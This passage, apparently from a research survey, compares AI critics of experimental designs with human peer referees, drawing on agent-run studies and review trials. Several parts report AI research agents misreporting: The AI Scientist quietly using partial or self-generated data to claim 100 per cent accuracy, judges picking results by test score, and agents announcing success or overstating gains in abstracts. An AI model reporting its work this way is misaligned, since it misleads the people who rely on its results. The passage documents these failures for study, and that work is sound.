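The repair was partial. The reviewer found that much of the draft's result still followed from exact moments, which are summaries of a distribution such as its average and spread. The forecast consisted of 50 simulated versions of the weather, and the study treated their moments as known without error. Exact moments rule out many distributions that estimated ones would allow. The final paper reports that the joint probabilities for all pairs of places nearly determine the answer, and states that this depends on the moments being exact.

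Run 016 was about where to check crops on the ground when estimating yearly changes in crop diversity. The agent first planned to use the same computer-classified crop map to calibrate and validate its method. The critic objected that both steps would share the map's errors, as with the shared classifier in the fine-tuning proposal. The agent then replaced the map with farmers' official declarations.

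But the reviewer found that the declarations now served two purposes too, supplying both the true crop at each location and the label an inspector would record there. As a result, the inspectors in the study never made a mistake. The final paper reports much smaller errors when inspectors revisit the same locations than when they visit new ones, and acknowledges that it treats the labels as perfectly repeatable. Real inspectors make errors, which would probably reduce the advantage of revisiting.

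In both runs, the fault that survived closely resembled the one the critic had named. The critic commented once, on an outline, and did not review the design that resulted from its comments. Another review would have cost only about two dollars, though the critic might have missed the new version of the fault too.

Run 014 tested a correction to satellite-based scores of change in tree cover. The critic improved the measurement by advising the agent to count false alarms and misses on later years instead of judging how smooth the scores looked. But it did not notice, as the reviewer later did, that the correction had almost nothing to correct, so its null effect was largely predictable. A short trial could have measured the error before the main study, and the system already runs such trials on its three leading candidates to see whether they are feasible.

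The most serious fault, in run 018, was in the results rather than the plan. The study tested whether embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images) help match wetlands with similar water patterns. The critic had made the test harder by requiring the embeddings to add something to data on terrain, surface water and drainage. The plan also included null controls, in which the agent shuffled the embeddings or changed the random seed. These controls changed the results as much as the real embeddings did, so the apparent gain could not be attributed to the embeddings' content.

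The draft's abstract still presented the gain as a result, although the agent had written a rule for such cases before it saw the data. The reviewer called this a critical fault, the only one in the five runs, and the agent changed its conclusion to say that the gain "was not established". A critic that approved the plan would have been right, because the controls made the correct conclusion possible. In another reporting fault, the draft abstract for run 017 led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results.

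The agent adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part. It had only two hours to respond when the findings arrived, which is enough time to rewrite an abstract but rarely enough to replace an experiment whose result is predictable. The loop included no review of the final versions.

Fujimura also had two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, review each final paper twice without seeing the records. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer "partly" predictable from the design. This agrees with the reviewer's findings on runs 014 to 016 but adds little to them, because many good experiments have a partly predictable answer and a rating that hardly varies cannot separate the circular studies from the others. The 20 reviews also cover only five papers.

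Five runs with one research model are a small sample. Fujimura did not run the system without the critic or the checks, so the studies might have been just as good without the critique. Three of the five first drafts had a result that the design at least partly determined or that rested on shared labels, but no comparison shows how many would have had one without the third check. All the judges were AI models, and Claude Opus 5.5 both reviewed the drafts and drafted Fujimura's paper from the records. A human evaluation is planned.

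### An auditor that could read the code

A critic needs more than a plausible description to notice that an experiment repeats earlier work. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves recommendation models, which predict how users will respond to videos or advertisements. One agent, the Assembler, drafts each proposal. Another, the Auditor, reads it in a separate context, can inspect the code and results of earlier experiments, and must approve the proposal before it goes ahead.

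One draft proposed combining changes from two earlier experiments. The Assembler attributed one component to the second experiment and proposed adding it to the model from the first. The Auditor compared the code and found that the first model already had that component. The new experiment would have repeated the first and left out the second's actual contribution, a step that rescales some of the model's internal values.

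The Assembler rewrote the plan around that step, but put the step in the wrong place. The revised plan also checked only whether the step was active, although the question was whether it improved the model's predictions. The Auditor rejected this version too, and approved the third. The exchange took about 27 minutes.

Another draft was supposed to correct a bias in one of a model's predictions, but the fix it proposed applied to a different prediction. The experiment could have succeeded as designed without correcting the original bias. The Auditor found the mismatch when it checked the earlier report and code, and one revision fixed it.

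Both drafts had already passed automated validation, which checks that required information is present and that references to code and model versions are valid. A valid reference can still point to irrelevant code. The repeated experiment is a clear example of a critic catching redundancy. The Auditor probably could not have caught it from the text alone, because the Assembler had attributed the component to the wrong source.

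The system's results do not measure how well the Auditor works, because Yang, Zhuang and colleagues report no comparison without it. Of 636 completed experiments that changed a model, 560 beat the business's existing model on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. In the longest-running setting, however, only 5 of 120 combinations scored better than every comparable earlier model in their line. Some of the other 115 may have been redundant designs that the Auditor approved, but sound experiments often fail to produce an improvement too.

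### Tests that could not tell two explanations apart

An experiment can also be uninformative because a simpler explanation predicts the same result. The AI physics laboratory in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) avoided this fault before it took any measurements. Its agents studied defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwave pulses. They derived a rule for predicting the response to one sequence of pulses from measured responses to other sequences.

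The first design used nine three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones to predict four more three-pulse sequences. The "principal investigator" agent rejected it because the nine sequences formed a complete grid, so ordinary interpolation could determine the four targets. Accurate predictions would therefore not have shown that the new rule was needed, which means the test was not severe in Mayo's sense.

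The replacement used only five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones, so interpolation could no longer give the answer. For one combination of the four targets, interpolation predicted zero and the new rule predicted 39.7 ± 1.3. The measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4.

An earlier run of this design had also met all ten accuracy criteria, but the principal investigator declared it inconclusive because two controls had failed. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped when somebody switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measurement procedure but not the criteria.

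The same agent had rejected 75 research proposals in about 30 hours, some because the answer was already known and others because no feasible test existed. The question it finally accepted was a reworked version of one it had rejected. Mansouri and colleagues do not report an independent assessment of the rejected proposals, so it is unclear how many others were worth reworking.

A test can also hide a real effect. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to repeat the analyses of ten published studies in many defensible ways. Before anyone read the results, a review agent checked the code against the planned analyses and the raw data. It recorded five faults serious enough to block the work and about 40 other major ones. Most were ordinary engineering problems, but two concerned the logic of a test.

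In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid permutation procedure a randomisation test. A randomisation test compares the real result with the results of other possible treatment assignments. If the procedure produces assignments that could not have happened, the p-value is invalid.

In the other case, the true effect had contaminated a placebo test. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, for example at a date when no policy changed. If the data around the false date include the real change, the placebo test picks up part of the real effect. The real result then stands out less by comparison, so a true effect can look like a null.

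In one of the ten studies, such a correction changed the pattern of results from not significant to significant. The study estimated the effect of a policy change on a single date, and the agents compared the result with results at 172 false dates. At first, many of the false dates were so close to the real one that their data included it, and the p-values on two measures were 0.09 and 0.12. After the false dates were moved further away in response to the code review, the p-values were 0.035 and 0.006.

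There was a good reason for the change, but another model later rejected the whole method because neither researchers nor nature assign calendar dates at random. Gao and Xiao describe their own choice as one defensible ruling. The critic found a real defect, but its correction did not settle whether the final test was valid.

These reviewers had a narrow task and could block the work. In an earlier pilot, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data and then revise their work after written reviews from other AI agents. Although 42 per cent of the agents changed their measure, the estimates remained about as far apart as before. Many of the differences came from equally defensible choices, so this result doesn't show that the reviewers missed errors.

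### Problems noticed only after the experiment

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from proposal to paper, three of which failed. The attempts mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the ideas in advance with four prompts, and another agent evaluated the results afterwards.

The first relevant failure produced an untestable null. The hypothesis was that a new planning method would avoid disasters better than an existing one in an unpredictable environment. The agents tested both in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The game was too easy, and both methods had a disaster rate of almost exactly zero. Neither could do noticeably better than the other, and more runs would not have helped. The agents also used only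 one random seed and replaced the proposed planning method with a simpler one when the original ran too slowly.

The agent that evaluated the output recognised that the experiment "failed to test the hypothesis in a meaningful performance regime". But the models had reflected on the hypothesis beforehand without noticing that it was too simple. A critic could have asked for a trial of the existing method alone, which would have revealed the near-zero disaster rate before anyone built the new method.

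The second failure was a comparison with a broken baseline. The plan trained an existing system called Dreamer on a fixed set of recorded data, although Dreamer needs to learn by acting in its environment. Programming errors weakened the baseline further, and it performed 95 per cent below its established level, so any difference between it and the new method would have been meaningless. Again, the agents discovered the flaw in the plan only when they evaluated the output.

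The fourth attempt, which became an accepted conference paper, began with a set of dependent tests. It concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. The agents proposed that a model's answers to a jailbreak would vary unusually widely in meaning. Their first hypothesis was that this variation detects jailbreaks better than a simple measure of consistency. Later hypotheses depended on the detector working. They held that it would also work on a second benchmark and that using it as a filter would reduce successful attacks by at least 25 percentage points.

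The agents tested the first hypothesis, and it failed. A revision agent then replaced the plan with a study of why the detector fails, so the agents did not run the original follow-up experiments. Running dependent tests in order avoids such unnecessary work, though Trehan and Chopra do not say that a critic recommended the order. The new plan was itself partly redundant. Its first hypothesis was that the detector does worse than simple methods on the first benchmark, where it had just failed. The second hypothesis, that the failure would extend to another benchmark, was more informative.

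Trehan and Chopra recommend a critic or verifier at every relevant stage, and say it should read raw results instead of the agents' own summaries, in which the agents tended to announce success. This advice is based on observing four projects, not on a controlled comparison, and the models used are now old.

More criticism does not help if agents respond to it superficially. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each of two research questions. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' AI reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and continued in the same direction. Their final papers presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings. Agents can report such results more honestly by adding caveats, but they need a new experiment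 or more data to make the null results informative.

### Faults visible only in logs and code

Some faults enter a study after the critic has approved the plan, and the finished paper may not mention them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined this problem in two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

Both systems try several versions of a study, and an internal judge chooses which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each judge sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the scores on the test data, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist's judge never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's judge chose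 it 1 per cent of the time before the reversal and 10 per cent afterwards.

Choosing a study by its test score and then reporting that score as evidence is circular. The component meant to judge quality introduced this circularity. If the paper describes only the winning version, readers cannot tell how many others the system tried.

The systems also changed their data without always reporting it. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent in three of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

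Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault: poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics, and results selected after seeing the test scores. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which contained it.

| What the auditor could read | Faulty projects detected | Clean projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
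| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than guessing. The logs and code helped with all four faults, and most with leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80.0 per cent. Part of that gain comes from how the test was built. Leakage was rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted it by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no evidence of the leakage.

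The auditor would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 10 of 100 projects contained a fault, it would catch about 8 and wrongly flag 27 others. Newer models may do better. The test covered leakage and selection on test scores, which overlap with circular design, but it did not cover redundancy or untestable nulls.

A proposal critic works before any logs exist. It can require the plan to specify which data the agents may use when choosing a result, but only a later check of the code and logs can confirm that the agents followed the plan.

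### Why these records give no miss rate

Gao and Xiao's reviewer recorded five blocking faults, but we can't tell from that record how many it missed. Calculating a miss rate requires a count of all the faults in the code, including those that nobody noticed. The reviewer would have missed none if the code contained only those five, but three-quarters if it contained 20.

Published cases are also selective, because developers naturally choose clear catches to illustrate how their system works, as with the two AgentX proposals. Even a complete list of rejections depends on what the checks can detect. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system whose code rejects any proposal without a stated falsification criterion, and later checks the claims in the resulting paper. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of all rejections concerned the selection of results, such as treating a non-significant analysis as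 a finding. *OmniScientist* presents this as a sign of where AI researchers most often go wrong, but the count would miss a circular design with every field complete, because the code can only confirm that the falsification field is filled in.

Repeating the review until the critic has no serious objections left does not solve the problem. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a critic with no memory of the earlier work audits the code that will score the experiments, looking for leakage and errors in the measures. The system limits the number of rounds because a model told to find problems will always find something. According to the paper, 5 to 10 rounds resolve all the substantive problems, leaving only trivial complaints, but this can only be judged for problems that somebody noticed.

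A later reviewer can reveal some of the faults a critic missed, as in Fujimura's runs, but the 40 later findings don't measure how many the critic missed. The critic read short outlines, while the reviewer read finished papers and their records. Some of the faults did not exist when the critic commented, and the agent had already repaired many of those the critic found.

Having two critics independently read the same unrevised plans would provide better evidence. If one finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second critic has found half of the first one's faults. If its 10 faults are also half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, and the first critic missed about 8. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the critics' misses are unrelated. If both critics tend to miss the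 same faults, the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

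## AI critics compared with human referees

An AI critic that misses half the faults in a research proposal may still be worth using if human referees would miss more. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have measured what referees miss by sending them manuscripts with deliberate errors. More recent studies compare human and AI reviews directly, but mostly to establish which is better, and they seldom count the faults found in each.

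### How many planted errors referees find

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition made a clear difference. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

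For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript claiming that the heart drug propranolol relieves migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to 262 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal, and 203 returned a review. Those who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors, those who asked for a revision found 30 per cent, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of all the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

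Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* A journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and gave them three published trial reports, each altered to contain nine major errors (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report (*Keep calm and carry on*). They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors.

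| Trial | Reviewers asked | Errors planted | Average share found by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 420 | 8 weaknesses | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 262 | 10 major errors | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 major errors in each of 3 papers | 29 to 33% |

Journals usually ask more than one referee. If three referees each find 30 per cent of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 66 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same obvious errors. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers detected biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers.

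*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another medical study, in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Training seems to help for a while. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new forms of peer review, describes an earlier experiment by Schroter's team in which trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but this advantage had disappeared six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Their recommendations may have been better justified, or the training may have made them stricter, as the strict prompt did with the models in SoundnessBench.

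These figures are not directly comparable with the detection rates of AI reviewers, such as the 61 per cent of planted astrophysics errors that GPT-5.5 found in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, because the papers, errors and task were different. A referee who has found two good reasons to reject a paper can stop there, whereas a model with detailed instructions goes on listing problems. Part of the gap in detection rates may therefore arise because referees don't write down every problem they notice.

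The best-documented errors in these trials do not involve redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls. They include biased randomisation, which makes a comparison unfair, and unsupported conclusions, which are faults in a paper's argument.

All these manuscripts also reported finished studies. The closest human counterpart to a critique loop is the Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to accept the paper before anyone collects data. No one appears to have counted the design faults that referees catch and miss at that stage.

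### Reviewers of the same grant application disagree

Studies of grant review mostly measure whether reviewers agree, not whether they find faults. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. One reason may be that the agency had eventually funded all 25, so the set included no really poor applications that every reviewer would mark down.

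Agreement between reviewers is low in ordinary funding rounds as well. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.2 across 4,000 British social-science proposals. It also cites evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals in their own area of expertise.

An AI critic that matches human scores hasn't shown that it can find faults, because agreement on scores doesn't show whether reviewers found them. Two reviewers may both see that the reminder study is too small for a null result to be informative, but disagree about whether that should sink an otherwise promising project. Two reviewers who both overlook a circular design may give it the same high score.

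### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The strongest result in favour of AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026), which compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The drafts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard University service that gets experts to comment on faculty members' papers before they go to a journal. These reviewers are a tougher benchmark than most because rapidPeer pays them, tells them that good work may lead to another paid assignment, and asks for at least a page and a half of constructive comments on the whole paper. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

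Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, and it had no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging, and it did not contain the judges' scoring guide.

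*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5, chosen as the judge because it comes from a different company, compared two reviews of a manuscript. GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven areas (theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources) applied to the manuscript. It then compared the reviews overall and in each area that applied. It made each comparison in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

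The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the judge, GPT-5.5, changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. The judge saw only the reviews in this overall comparison, so it could not check whether a criticism was true of the paper. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full manuscript, the AI review still won at least 132 times and the human review never won. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain but that hardly affects the conclusion.

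Three former editors of leading journals each judged 10 randomly chosen pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 (87 per cent). According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, nobody had told them that one review in each pair came from an AI. If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 95 per cent. It should be wider because there were only three editors, and each editor's taste affects ten judgements. On their project page, King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, overall and in every area.

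King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims about the manuscripts, counting a claim as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. In the matched condition, 57 of 1,039 claims in the AI reviews were incorrect (5.5 per cent), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9 per cent). This is useful evidence on false alarms, but the check would not identify criticisms that are correct and trivial, which also waste a proposer's time.

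### How far the judges can be trusted

A preference for polished or longer writing is unlikely to explain why an AI judge favours AI reviews over human ones. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it when the comparison included only reviews of similar length.

An AI judge could still be biased toward AI reviews, because two models trained on much the same literature may share an idea of which comments belong in a good review. Rewriting a human review wouldn't remove this bias, since it changes the wording but not the points. In Havranek and Irsova's experiment, AI judges ranked the journals' own referee reports far lower than the authors did. The editors' verdicts are therefore better evidence than GPT-5.5's, even though there are far fewer of them.

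The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism was specific and well argued, but not whether it misread the paper or whether both reviews had missed the main problem. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects this and other objections from researchers who went through the appendix to King and Worthington's paper. Erz writes that there are strong signs the editors were not experts in the papers' subjects. A language model generated the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions drawn up by people. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe the collection as ranging from statistical work to purely qualitative studies.

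Erz nevertheless believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and runs drafts through one before showing them to colleagues. The objection about quantitative papers also matters less here than in peer review generally, because most proposals in a critique loop are for quantitative experiments.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or test whether AI reviews help editors decide what to publish. They disclose that they created and run rapidPeer, though their result does not favor the service's human reviewers.

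The experiment's biggest limitation for a critique loop is that nobody knew which faults the drafts contained. If a draft used the same data to select its cases and test its hypothesis, and neither review mentioned this circularity, the better-written review would still win the comparison and the results would not show that both reviews had missed the fault. The experiment therefore supports using a model like Opus 4.8 to write useful comments, but it gives no miss rate for any kind of fault.

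### The choice of human reviewer, and the length of the review

AI reviewers have a smaller lead in other comparisons, partly depending on which human reviewers they are compared with. The project page of Carnegie Mellon University's CMU Paper Reviewer reports a study in which expert scientists judged each point in a review separately. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human reviewer on 73.4 per cent of papers, but the top-rated one on only 48.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or exceeded the top-rated reviewer on less than a third of papers. All three models are older than Opus 4.8.

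*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) measures how many of the concerns in human reviews an AI review also raises. The AI reviews covered more of them than an individual human reviewer did, but the advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for length. GPT was better at recovering concerns that the study classed as essential than minor ones. It also raised many concerns that no human reviewer had mentioned, each of which someone would have to check.

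A longer review can contain more good points and more bad ones. On a benchmark of 78 papers, the Carnegie Mellon tool averaged 4.7 points per review with a precision of 95.5 per cent, while OpenAIReview averaged 18.6 points with a precision of 57.6 per cent. The Carnegie Mellon tool therefore made between four and five good points per review and almost no bad ones, compared with about 11 good points and eight bad ones from OpenAIReview. The longer list may be the better choice if a missed fault would waste a month of laboratory work, but the shorter one is safer if the proposer follows every suggestion without checking it.

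### Conflicting results from two medical journals

Two other studies from 2026 point in opposite directions. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) concluded that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. According to King and Worthington's summary, the evidence came from 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, and the human reports raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at the content of the reviews, whereas King and Worthington asked judges which reviews they preferred, so both results could be right. The reviewing systems also differed, and Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting is hard for an ordinary chatbot to match.

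The other study favours AI. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared the 77 original human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal (20 accepted, 20 rejected) with 41 new reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in a single template, removing numbered lists and other signs of AI writing, and two editors then scored them without knowing their origin.

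The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews were significantly better on five of seven qualities, including precision and the usefulness of their suggestions, though their table also marks a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript, as significant. Each quality had a scale of only 0 to 2, and the AI reviews came close to the maximum on nearly all of them. Such a scale can show that a review is competent, but it can't distinguish a good review from one that finds a flaw everyone else missed.

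Zancanaro and colleagues mainly measured agreement with the journal's decision. The AI's recommendation matched the decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5 per cent), and the majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9 per cent), excluding eight manuscripts on which the reviewers were tied. The difference was not significant, and they conclude that AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human ones. That claim needs something like an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference does not rule out a large gap. By a rough calculation that treats the two groups as separate samples, the data are compatible with the AI agreeing with the journal anywhere from 26 percentage points less often than the human reviewers to 17 points more often.

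The measure is also partly circular. The editors read the human reviews before making their decisions, so some agreement between the two is built in, which favours the human reviewers. The AI may also have had an advantage. The models ran in a "deep research" mode, which normally includes web search, and all 40 manuscripts have since been published. If a paper was already online, the model could have found which journal had published it.

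The AI reviewers asked for major revisions in 24 reviews and recommended rejection in 17. They never recommended acceptance or a minor revision. The study counted a major revision as a vote in favour. Human reviewers' recommendations varied more, and one of their 77 reviews recommended acceptance outright.

### AI reviews for 22,977 conference papers

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

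The system examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The finished review contained no score or recommendation.

Authors, reviewers and senior members of the programme committee returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.49 points higher for suggestions on research design. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The exceptions were technical errors in the review itself, unhelpful suggestions, and overemphasis on minor issues, where the AI reviews did worse by 0.38 points.

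These ratings come from people who chose to answer the survey and knew which review was the AI's. Authors supplied about 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 per cent of the ratings of AI reviews, so the averages compare different mixes of people. Authors also had more reason to resent the human reviews, because those came with scores that could get their papers rejected. Biswas and colleagues found that the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members, which fits that explanation.

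Committee members also answered two questions more directly about detection. Forty-seven per cent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21 per cent disagreed. But 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14 per cent disagreed. The answers suggest that people and models miss different things, which is the main argument for using both. In the written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. AI critics may therefore struggle to spot redundant experiments, since redundancy depends partly on what an experiment would add.

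Only 14 per cent of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors. A language model made 783 alterations to papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether each review identified the change.

| Part of the paper altered | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
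|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The evaluations row is the closest to experimental design, and the system found three-quarters of those errors. It did worst on significance. The stage devoted to significance caught 53 per cent of those errors, but only 45 per cent reached the final review, so the system lost some correct findings when it put the review together. A critique loop that condenses several critics' comments into one report could lose objections in the same way.

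The 63.9 per cent result shows that a staged review beats a single prompt, but no human referee reviewed the altered papers, so the result can't show whether AI reviewers find more errors than people do.

### Scoring UK grant applications

In the largest comparison using real proposals, Thelwall and colleagues had six language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils, the Economic and Social Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Each application had scores from expert reviewers, and those that did well also had preliminary scores from members of the panel that would decide on funding.

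The councils kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so Thelwall and colleagues could use only models that run offline. They chose small and medium-sized open models, such as Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. These were far weaker than the best models available at the time, so the results provide little evidence of how a frontier model would perform.

Gemma 3 27B did best. Thelwall and colleagues asked it to score each application ten times, with slightly different wording, and took the average.

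| Average correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| An individual reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| An individual panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model was only slightly worse than a human reviewer at predicting what another reviewer would say, mainly because human reviewers are so poor at it. Its correlation with the average of the reviewers' scores was 0.26. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.24 correlation between individual reviewers, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, making it easier to match than a single score. A fairer comparison is with the correlation of about 0.34 that a fourth human reviewer would have with the average of three reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 with one another.

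The gap with panel members is much larger, but the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. Panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make their scores more alike. The model saw neither, and it was given only the sections on the project's vision and approach, although the scoring criteria also covered the team, ethics and costs.

Gemma's scores were higher than the reviewers' and closer together. In one engineering round, Gemma's scores averaged 4.70 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 4.37 and 0.82 for the reviewers. A fixed pass mark would therefore approve too many applications, as with most of the models in SoundnessBench under the ordinary prompt. Thelwall and colleagues used the scores only to rank applications. If the average human score is right, Gemma's ranking would pick the better of two applications 57 to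 61 per cent of the time. The equivalent estimate for the experts in TASTE is 77 per cent, but those pairs were chosen for a clear difference.

An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that AI scores for proposals depend on the experimental design. Thelwall and colleagues describe a test on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, in which Gemma's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it was given only the title and summary and 0.24 when it was given the full text. If the scores depended on the methods, the full text should have raised the correlation. However, the sample is small and the drop could be due to chance. Correlations between AI and expert scores also vary widely with the setting, and at one physics facility they ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across years and tools.

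Thelwall and colleagues suggest using the models to pick out the weakest applications for quick rejection, or in place of one reviewer among several. They do not think the models should replace expert judgement at the final stage. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses language models to flag applications unlikely to succeed, and people check the flagged applications before rejecting any.

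### Useful comments, matching scores and detected faults

A review can be useful to its reader, agree with other reviewers, or identify a real fault, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a human referee and an AI critic review the version of the fine-tuning proposal in which the same classifier selects the sales scripts and scores the answers. The referee writes three lines, pointing out that the classifier's errors would affect both steps and recommending rejection. The AI critic writes two pages with a dozen correct suggestions about sample size, scoring and clarity, and recommends a revision, but does not mention the classifier.

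Editors who had not read the proposal would probably prefer the AI's review. If most other referees had also missed the circularity, the AI's verdict would agree more closely with theirs as well. Only a test that takes the classifier into account would favour the human referee. The same measures could undervalue a terse AI critic if it had found the fault and the human referee had missed it.

King and Worthington's comparisons and the AAAI-26 survey mainly measure usefulness, and the UK study measures agreement. Zancanaro and colleagues measured both. The medical trials from 1998 and 2008 measured error detection only in people, and the planted-error test at AAAI-26 measured it only in AI. The direct comparisons are therefore weakest on detection, which matters most to a proposer who wants to avoid a wasted experiment.

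No published study appears to have given human referees and AI critics the same proposals with known cases of redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls. SoundnessBench comes close, but its labels record only general soundness. The human comparisons in Tampered ML checked the planted flaws, not the reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues mention a study by Thorne and colleagues in which models commented on six research proposals. The comments gave reviewers some useful suggestions but were not good enough to replace the reviewers.

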